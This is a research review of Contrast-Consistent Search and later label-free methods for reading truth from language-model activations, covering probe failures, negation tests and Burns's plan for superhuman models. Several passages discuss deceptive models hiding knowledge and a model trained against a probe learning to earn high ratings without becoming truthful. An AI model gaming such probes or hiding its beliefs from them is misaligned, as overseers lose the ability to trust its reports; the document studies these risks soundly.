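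Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while remaining fairly accurate on everything else. This is more worrying than a general loss of accuracy because checking the probe on other topics would not reveal it. The principal component and k-means mostly kept giving the right topic. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the texts ended with a sentence about which choice "Alice says". If Alice always gets companies wrong, a text in which she does so accurately describes her behaviour, so even a probe that tracks truth could rate it as true.

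The results vary a good deal between models. This table shows what the CCS probes learned:

| Distraction | Chinchilla | T5 | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Often the word on reviews and BoolQ; sometimes the word on DBpedia | Similar on reviews and BoolQ, less accurate; near chance on DBpedia | Sometimes the word, but more resistant |
| Stated opinion | Mostly Alice's opinion | Mostly Alice's opinion | Mixed, and only after the prompt repeated her opinion |
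| Opinion shown by example | Alice's answers in almost half the probes | Mostly whether the text was about a company | The right topic |

T5-FLAN-XXL was affected least, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training is the reason. Laurito and colleagues later tested Mistral 7B and found a milder version of the second result, with most of their CCS probes following neither Alice nor the review. The experiments show that CCS can find a feature other than the intended one, but they don't measure how often it does so when nobody has planted one. The same team also looked for ordinary data on which CCS would pick up a political group's mistaken beliefs, and found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

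### Wordings without a distraction

In a less artificial test, Farquhar and colleagues compared three ways of asking whether an answer from TruthfulQA was true. The plain version gave only the question and the answer. The "literal" version first asked for careful answers that avoid common myths, and the "professor" version gave the same instructions as if to a Professor Smith. They took this text unchanged from the original TruthfulQA paper to avoid choosing wording that suited their argument.

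With Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the lowest accuracy, and the gap was largest for the principal component and k-means. The literal version also raised accuracy, so the improvement did not depend on the professor. The differences were less systematic for the other two models, and T5's accuracy was mostly at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method for detecting truth. But the instructions may change the model's activations and not only the probe. Burns and colleagues said from the start that CCS requires a model to actively evaluate whether its input is true, and a warning about myths may prompt a model to do that. In plots of Chinchilla's activations, true and false answers separated more clearly after the instructions. Even if this defends the probe, someone using CCS on questions without known answers would have to choose a wording without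 knowing which one makes the model evaluate whether its input is true, and the most accurate wording here was not the default.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how often CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer. Two methods that are each 90% accurate and whose errors are independent would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. In every setting, the two methods agreed more often than calculations like this predict. Farquhar and colleagues see this as evidence that the consistency rule contributes little, in line with the earlier finding that both methods get most of their accuracy from the contrast pairs. However, any two methods would normally show some extra agreement, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions.

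### Combinations of features

The result with random words puzzled some readers at first, because a probe that only detects "Banana" would have a high consistency loss. In an online discussion, one of the paper's co-authors explained that the probes had followed a separate direction for the combination of the random word and the answer word, as described earlier.

This explanation assumes that the model has such a direction, which one researcher thought very unlikely. A model has no obvious use for the combination of "ends in Banana" and "says positive". Representing every pair of features this way would also require a vast number of directions.

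The sceptic tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, using statements about cities and their negations, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". The combined feature was whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice" and containing "not". A supervised linear probe detected it with almost perfect accuracy, even after the sceptic subtracted the averages of the negated and ordinary statements from their respective groups. This subtraction makes "not" itself undetectable, and CCS does the same to the answer word. The sceptic conceded the point. Someone else who tried a similar combination on another model reached only about 75% accuracy, despite more than 90% for each feature alone, so the effect is not always as strong.

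In the test with cities, the combination accounted for much less of the variation than the features that made it up. It appeared only from the sixth principal component onwards, while "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third. Most probes would find these stronger features first. CCS is more likely to find the combination, because normalization and pairing discard the stronger features. Most of what remains is combinations with the answer word. Truth is one of these, so a stricter normalization that removed them all would also remove truth.

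The same finding suggests a simpler explanation for good results on film reviews. If a model represents the combination of "the review contains 'great'" and "the answer is positive", a probe could add up many such combinations and judge most reviews correctly without using any general notion of truth. The transfer results count against this as a full explanation, because combinations of words from product reviews should be little help in choosing the right ending to a story.

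The researchers who ran the original experiments no longer look to consistency alone for a solution. Farquhar and colleagues suggest studying the model's internals to find out whether it represents truth in a structurally different way from other features.

### Negated statements

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, later published in *Philosophical Studies* (2024). They tested CCS and a supervised probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell, and reported that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". A shorter version for a general audience, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, identifies the model as LLaMA 30b.

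The two methods failed in different ways. Supervised probes did not generalize from ordinary statements to negated ones. A reliable lie detector would at least have to rate "Paris is not in France" as false if it rates "Paris is in France" as true. According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary of the paper, CCS sometimes learned features that were uncorrelated with truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that these methods are unlikely to work for conceptual reasons, even if language models do have beliefs. They object to CCS because consistency cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth. A flat-earther who accepts a claim will normally reject its negation, so the flat-earther's opinions pass the consistency test as well as the facts do. Farquhar and colleagues later proved theorems that extend this objection even to features that don't represent anyone's opinion.

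### Truth directions in more capable models

The failure on negated statements may have come more from the models than from the probes. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this by training four kinds of supervised probe on ordinary statements and testing them on negations of the same statements. The six topics included animals, cities, chemical symbols and Spanish–English translations. They counted a topic as a success if the probe ranked true negated statements above false ones more often than chance.

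| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

The choice of probe made little difference from the chat version of Llama 2 13B upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes find it where it exists. They also checked that probes can't create such a direction when the model has none. On statements about animals, probes ranked the answers perfectly with Llama 3.1 8B but scored only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

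Beating chance is a weak test, but a probe can fail it even when the model has a truth direction. Suppose a model has one axis for truth and another that matches truth for ordinary statements but is reversed for negated ones. Training a probe only on ordinary statements does not distinguish the two axes, so the probe will probably use both. On negated statements the two cancel out, and the probe fails even though the first axis alone would have worked. Schouten and Bloem found some evidence for this in Llama 2 7B. When they searched for directions using contrast pairs made from statements about cities and their negations, the top direction separated true from false. Searching with both forms, as CCS does when its pairs are real negations, can therefore succeed on a model where training with one form fails.

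The other evidence from Bao and colleagues gives more support to a general truth direction, although it comes from supervised probes. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". On three of the topics, they did better with "and" than with "or", as CCS did in the tests with compound sentences described earlier. The same probes generalised to exam questions, trivia and questions about a given passage. When the researchers used one of the probes to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, 80% of the answers passed. Accuracy was 55% among all the answers and 64% among those that passed.

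Wrong examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on these probes as right ones. This seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a truth probe's ratings reversed after the prompt introduced an "opposite day". However, the two tests used different models, and an explicit instruction to reverse the answers may affect a model more than a few errors it could ignore.

Even a direction that works for every logical form could stand for something other than truth. Bao and colleagues say their probes probably capture the overlap between objective facts and what people widely believe, since models learn from text that people wrote. Greater capability doesn't remove this ambiguity. Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 models prompted to lie, all four of their lie detectors worked better on more capable models, but those that used activations or output probabilities still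 did much worse on models trained to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth is not correlated with the concepts that usually accompany it.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) question whether two categories are enough. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, they identify three flawed assumptions in existing methods for probing truth and propose a supervised alternative with more than two classes. CCS is limited to two classes because its loss penalizes anything in between.

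### Checking harmful statements for consistency

The most recent variant of CCS, polarity-aware CCS, uses the consistency of its answers to diagnose the model rather than to make the probe more accurate. It tests whether a model's activations represent a harmful statement and its safe counterpart as opposites. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) presented it at the AAAI conference in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*.

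Each item consists of a safe statement, such as "Feminists advocate equality", and a harmful one that contradicts it. The researchers add "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four texts, and train an ordinary CCS probe on them. They then compute two numbers from the four probabilities:

- **Polar consistency** compares agreeing with the safe statement to rejecting the harmful one, and rejecting the safe statement to agreeing with the harmful one. It is half the sum of the two squared differences, so it is near 0 if the probe treats the statements as opposites. It becomes negative if the probe favours the safe statement with one answer word and the harmful statement with the other.
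- **The contradiction index** multiplies the two "Yes" probabilities together, does the same with the two "No" probabilities, and adds the results. It is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a polar consistency of 0, which looks ideal, but its contradiction index is 0.5.

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the measures with made-up probabilities, including these:

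| Probe favours | Safe, "Yes" | Safe, "No" | Harmful, "Yes" | Harmful, "No" | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

The two rows get almost the same scores although they describe opposite preferences. Like the CCS loss, the measures reward a clean division regardless of which side is which. A model could therefore get good scores while consistently favouring harmful claims, and ruling this out requires labels.

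The researchers tested 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. In models with at least two billion parameters, the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy in about half the layers, compared with about a fifth of the layers in smaller models. Models trained on instructions or on related tasks generally had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.27 on average and the contradiction index by 0.32. Switching from negated pairs to a set that also included freely reworded ones changed these measures by only 0.03 and 0.07. The word "not" was about equally common in safe and harmful statements, so a probe could not have separated them by detecting that word alone. The control is good evidence that the probe depends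 on how negation changes a sentence's meaning.

The result on safe and harmful statements is weaker evidence that the probe detects what the model represents as true. These statements also differ in how offensive they are and in whether a polite speaker would agree with them, and removing "not" changes those properties as much as it changes truth. On COPA, an unpleasant event was enough to shift the top contrastive direction away from the right answer, and the safe and harmful statements differ far more in tone than COPA's events do. Instruction training often teaches models to reject offensive claims, so the better scores of instruction-tuned models could reflect a clearer representation of what is acceptable to say.

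## The plan to use it on questions people cannot check

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on questions with known answers, but Burns wanted to use CCS on questions without them. In December 2022, Burns published an argument that success on questions people can answer should also be evidence about how CCS performs on questions they can't.

### The argument for working without labels

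Burns imagines "GPT-n", a future language model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes good at predicting articles nobody has written yet. Such a model would contain information about the world that people don't have, and nobody knows how to get it out. Training the model on human ratings of truthfulness doesn't solve the problem, because people will sometimes reward false answers when they can't assess them. Limiting the model to answers people can assess would leave much of its information unused.

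The argument for CCS goes as follows:

1. GPT-3 knew at most about as much as people do, so human feedback was more or less enough to train it. For GPT-n it would not be, so researchers need methods that still work where people can't supervise.
2. A method that learns from human labels gets worse when questions become too hard for people, because the labels get worse.
3. A method without labels handles both kinds of question in the same way, so nothing in its training has to change when people no longer know the answers.
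4. Success on questions people can answer is therefore some evidence of success on harder ones.

Burns assumes that GPT-n does not actively try to hide its representations. This assumption excludes deliberately deceptive models, whose hidden knowledge people would most want to recover.

The last step is the weakest because CCS treats questions people can check and questions they can't in the same way, and the model may not. Burns acknowledged this, guessing that the models of 2022 represented roughly "what a human would say is true" and nothing closer to the truth, but that GPT-n might also represent its own view. Human opinion and the model's own view mostly agree on ordinary questions, so a probe that follows human opinion would pass every available test.

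In an online discussion of the argument, one commenter doubted that working without labels was the method's main advantage. The commenter argued that if truth is a simple direction, a supervised probe with enough regularization should find it too, and that otherwise a search without labels will probably also fail. The most important factor, in the commenter's view, was how simply models represent truth. The commenter thought label-free methods were mainly useful as a check, because a probe that needs labels to work well has probably overfitted to them. Burns largely agreed, but hoped that combining enough properties of truth could identify it even where models represent it less simply.

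### What Burns said the paper did not show

Burns listed several things that the experiments did not establish:

- Future models will represent the truth of a statement simply, even when people don't know whether it is true.
- Existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.
- CCS can separate what a model believes from what a person would say.
- CCS can recover knowledge that people lack.
- CCS can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive.
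- The method is ready for practical use.

The paper's evidence therefore supports a much narrower claim, that unlabelled activations are often enough to sort answers to ordinary questions.

### Three worries about GPT-n

Burns had three worries about applying CCS to GPT-n. The least serious was that the method was unreliable, since Burns expected further experiments to improve it.

A more serious worry was that GPT-n might encode a great deal of knowledge without computing whether a particular sentence is true. Burns compared this to MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language. To argue that GPT-n would connect its knowledge to sentences, Burns imagined a prompt containing correct answers to very hard questions that the model can answer but people can't. A good predictor should continue with more correct answers, which requires it to infer that the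 text is truthful, much as it infers the tone of a review to predict the next sentence.

Nobody could write this prompt, because it requires answers that people lack. Burns suggested instead prompting GPT-n to treat a truthful, superhuman speaker as a possible author of the text. Burns estimated a probability of about 75 to 80% that GPT-n would represent truth in the required way or could easily be modified to do so. Most of that probability came from the possibility of modifying it. The commenter thought the odds were better than even, but found the argument incomplete because a model could represent the truth in a form that is harder to read than the answer that best fits its training data.

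The remaining worry was that CCS would find human beliefs instead of the model's own. Burns thought this was likely by default, but solvable if three hypotheses held:

- **There are few candidates.** GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of "truth-like" features. It may often be useful to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates in particular would.
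- **Researchers can list them.** They could run CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
- **The model's own belief is on the list.** Researchers would then only have to identify it.

A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so k bits can pick out one candidate from 2ᵏ. Burns expected one to three bits, or two to eight candidates, to be enough, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

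Burns also proposed a way to choose between the two features without labels. On questions that only GPT-n can answer, a feature for human belief should give a probability near 0.5, while a feature for the model's own belief should give one near 0 or 1. This could work when people know that they don't know the answer, but people are often confidently wrong. On a common misconception, both features would give probabilities near 0 or 1, and the test would not show which to trust.

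Another candidate might be what a deceptive AI would say. Burns guessed that a simulated liar would have to keep track of its lies. If so, the two candidates' disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. Burns presented this as a rough sketch and did not test it.

### How many bits it would take

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger argued that identifying the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits. The estimate comes from the 20 perpendicular, similarly accurate probes described earlier. Choosing one of 20 takes only about 4.3 bits, which is close to Burns's estimate. But Roger found that combinations of the probes often worked too, once their scale and bias were adjusted. If each probe can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, and choosing among them takes 20 bits.

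Roger's figure counts directions, while Burns cared only about the answers they give. If all the combinations gave the same answers, no bits would be required. The figure is a lower bound only if the combinations give different answers to questions people cannot check. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it used questions with known answers. For the same reason, it does not support Burns's estimate of one to three bits.

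Another commenter showed how the number of truly different candidates could become very large. Suppose a model stores each fact on its own axis, with +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation. With three facts, the direction (1, 1, 1) classifies all three statements as true, while (1, −1, 1) classifies only the second as false. Both directions give opposite values to every statement and its negation, so they pass the consistency test equally well. With d facts there are 2ᵈ such directions, or eight for three facts, each giving a different set of answers.

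The commenter thought this exact encoding was unlikely, but expected models to group facts, for instance into claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Each way of labeling those groups true or false would then give another candidate truth-like feature. A critic replied that a network's parameters limit how many features it can represent, so the number can't grow exponentially. The commenter answered that they were counting any direction with a low CCS loss as a truth-like feature, whether or not the network uses it.

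If so many candidates exist, people might use them all instead of choosing one. The same commenter proposed an alarm that searches for any consistent probe that separates a proposed action from obviously good ones. If the model's own belief is among the candidates and classifies the action as bad, the alarm will go off. It will also go off when only some other candidate classifies it as bad, so avoiding misses this way means accepting false alarms.

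### Other agents' beliefs

Burns's hypotheses allow for a handful of viewpoints, but a capable model may represent many. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probes sometimes learned the opinion of a character called Alice, and they predict that more sophisticated searches will also pick up simulations of other entities' knowledge. In an online discussion of their paper, they argued that these entities need not be human. A superhuman model might simulate another superhuman agent, or a near copy of itself that is wrong only about the point in question. Such an agent would be confident on questions people can't answer, so its answers would pass Burns's test for the model's own belief.

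When they wrote the paper, they thought there was a more than 95% chance that CCS would not directly help to implement alignment strategies, and about a 70% chance that label-free methods based on consistency in general would not. They had no solid experimental evidence on how many viewpoints models represent, and they thought it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from its simulations. If so, a search would have to target that difference, and they had tried and failed to find a way to do this.

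One reader doubted that a model trained only to predict human text has beliefs of its own to find. The reader argued that such a model simulates people, so the closest thing it has to a belief is an average of human opinion. A separate belief might appear only after further training gave the model a consistent character. Burns guessed something similar about the models of 2022. If he was right, experiments on those models could not test the step that matters most for GPT-n.

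Another objection was that, even if a probe worked, a model trained to produce answers the probe rates as true could learn to get high ratings without becoming truthful. Burns agreed that CCS was not robust enough to be used in training this way, but thought that reading a model's beliefs without training on the probe's ratings would still be a large step forward.

### The review of January 2024

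In January 2024, a reviewer of the paper and of Burns's argument concluded that the results were "somewhat overstated" and that CCS in its original form did not look particularly promising. The reviewer relied on later work by others and ran no new experiments. The reviewer mainly objected that CCS often finds some other prominent feature, that the contrast pairs matter more than the loss, and that using test labels to choose the sign weakens the claim that CCS uses no labels.

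The reviewer still credited Burns with trying the obvious experiment when others, including the reviewer, expected it to fail. Burns's separate argument received more praise than the paper because it set out the limits of the results. Another commenter thought the ideas had held up well, but that many people had dramatically overrated the results because they misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done and why it worked.

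### A test built to resemble the real use

Canavan and colleagues argue that the standard datasets are too easy because truth is usually the most prominent feature, the right answers are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these properties and used them to test CCS, the top principal component, several ways of prompting the model, and a probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons. Comparing the labelled probe with CCS and the top principal component shows whether training with labels on easy questions works better than training without labels on hard ones.

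In one test, Llama 3.1 8B received the maths prompts described earlier, in which a professor's remark supports one of two solutions at random. Adding the remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points.

Less meaningful changes had smaller effects. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and rewriting the solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This fits what Farquhar and colleagues found with Alice, but here the problem also affected prompting and the probe trained with labels.

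### Fact and political leaning

The professor's remark was an artificial addition, so Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods on LIAR, a set of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated in this test. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers mostly matched the political labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method still agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones. The only exceptions were probes that combined many principal components.

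The same thing happened with comments on news articles. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least roughly as well as explicitness. The exception this time was bootstrapped prompting, which reuses the model's own answers as examples.

LIAR is the closest of these tests to Burns's worry about human beliefs, because the feature that replaced truth was already in the data. It also shows that asking the right question in the prompt does not make truth the most prominent feature. A stronger model might do better, though, because judging a politician's claim without looking anything up can be hard for a model with 8 billion parameters.

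### Training sets with only right or wrong solutions

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training set from 0 to 100%, using prompts with one solution each. CCS did much worse when every solution was correct, as one would expect from normalization, and so did the top principal component.

By the same reasoning, training only on incorrect solutions should have failed too, but both methods did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how wrong they appear to the model. An obvious mistake and a subtle one would have different values along the truth direction, and subtracting the average would preserve that difference.

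The result is less reassuring than it looks because a capable model's answers would probably be mostly correct, and that kind of imbalance harmed the probes. Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the data roughly with a weak method, then resampling it to make it more balanced. But the rough labels could follow a feature other than truth.

### Confidence where there is no right answer

Some questions have no factual answer, and a good method should show less confidence in its answers to them. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with liberal and conservative value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental liberty. They used Llama 3.1 70B, and measured relative confidence with this formula:

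relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the scores on maths and P for those on politics. Var is their variance and μ their average. These made-up scores show how it works:

| Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | All 0 | 1 |
| Half +1, half −1 | Half +1, half −1 | 0.5 |
| Half 5, half 3 | Half +1, half −1 | 0.1 |

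In the first row, the method gives confident answers only about maths, as it should. In the second, its answers are equally confident about maths and politics. In the third, it mainly separates maths from politics.

Some methods ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones with a score above 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. But every method without correct labels for the mixed data had a relative confidence below 0.6. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, gives different reasons for different methods. Some label-free methods, including CCS, had learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting treated value judgements like facts and called all the liberal answers correct.

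The mixture is unrealistic, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and its two parts are unusually easy to tell apart. But the CCS loss should produce overconfident probes, since it penalizes even justified uncertainty. This overconfidence also undermines Burns's test for human belief, which needs a probe whose output is uncertain when the feature it follows provides no answer.

### Two attempted repairs

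Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. In the first, they trained a probe using the CCS loss on hard questions and a supervised loss on easy ones, so that the labels might rule out features such as political leaning. In the second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or its accuracy on easy questions. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable on all the tests.

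They warn that such failures could go unnoticed. Someone who tested a method only on ordinary maths problems would see good results. If they then used it to look for illegal actions by an AI that people could not recognize, they would have no labels to show that the method was tracking something else.

### From activations to the model's own labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the 2025 method whose benchmark results appeared earlier, keeps the aim of working without labels but uses the model's outputs instead of its activations. Burns was a co-author. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe the goal as a set of labels that are logically consistent and "mutually predictable". The second condition means that the model can predict each label from all the others:

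P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ its label. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates the idea with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking software tests.

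The labels false, true, false, true all follow from one idea of harmlessness, so each helps the model predict the rest. The reversed labels are also consistent with each other, but they contradict what the model has learned about the word "harmless", which makes them less probable. ICM can therefore use the meaning of the task description to decide which set of labels is correct, whereas the CCS loss is the same for both.

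Mutual predictability alone can reward giving every example the same label. ICM's score, α·P − I, subtracts a penalty for contradictions, I, which discourages this but can be too small. Suppose four examples form two contradictory pairs, and the model gives each of the sensible labels a probability of 0.9. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If all four are instead labeled "true" and each label has a probability of 0.95, α·P is about −10. Each contradictory pair counts twice, so the penalty is 4 and the score is about −14, which is still higher than −21. The researchers found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

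### ICM against human labels

In the earlier benchmark results, ICM's labels were slightly better training data than human labels on Alpaca, the set of paired replies. Each training example had only one human label, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people. The result therefore shows an advantage over ordinary crowdsourced labels, but not over the best labels people can produce.

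In a test closer to Burns's goal, the task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM was right 80% of the time, about the same as using the correct labels, so it brought out an ability that the annotators could not have taught the model. Researchers could confirm this only because the dataset records who wrote each post.

The researchers also trained two versions of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, each using a different reward model to rate its replies. Both reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs of replies, one with ICM's labels and the other with high-quality human labels. On average, the two assistants scored about the same. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models produced these scores, so the comparison doesn't show which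 assistant's replies were more truthful.

Human labels had a clearer advantage in tests of the reward models. With 5,000 examples, ICM did slightly better than human labels on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average on Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult sets of questions, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while Claude 4 Sonnet trained on human labels reached 66%. The researchers still expect ICM to do better than human labels on future tasks where models know much more than people do.

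ICM also depends on how salient a concept is to the model. The researchers made pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM understandably did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task pointed to the sun. The same dependence is a problem if a common human error is more salient than the truth.

### How much of ICM's success needs ICM

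*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tested in early 2026 which parts of ICM were necessary. Four examples with random labels helped the model understand the task, raising accuracy by about 10 points on maths and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca and maths, fine-tuning the model on its own zero-shot answers, after making them consistent with each other, worked almost as well as fine-tuning it on correct labels. Neither result required a search for mutually predictable labels.

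The original prompts also ended in an extra space, which may have lowered the scores of both zero-shot prompting and ICM. In the test with blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy at about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original experiment. Zero-shot prompting was therefore already much more accurate than the human annotators, and most of the model's superhuman ability on this task could be elicited without ICM.

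ICM's high score on TruthfulQA may be inflated because the original experiment used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to receive the same label. For example, if three wrong answers had to match and one was obviously false, the model could infer that the other two were also false. Some of ICM's large lead over CCS may therefore come from label information that ICM was not supposed to use.

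Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. Stopping at peak accuracy would have required the labels that the method is meant to replace. The search was also slow, because each new label requires the model to process all the earlier ones again, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

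In an online discussion of ICM, one researcher reported that a probe trained to find mutually predictable labels closed almost the whole gap to supervised probes on several datasets. Follow-up work showed that CCS did about as well. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that both methods reward a wide margin between the two groups of answers. Mutual predictability alone therefore can't explain ICM's better benchmark results.

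*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation for why such methods can match supervised training. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which won't generalize to new questions. Favouring answers that are coherent under the pretrained model narrows the choice, much as regularization does for a probe. On this account, the pretrained model is the best available basis for that choice because it was trained on the most data. But that data is mostly human writing, so a widely shared mistake can also be coherent.

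Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to recover superhuman knowledge from very powerful models. Their example is questions on which a human belief is consistent, salient and wrong, the case that worried Burns in 2022.
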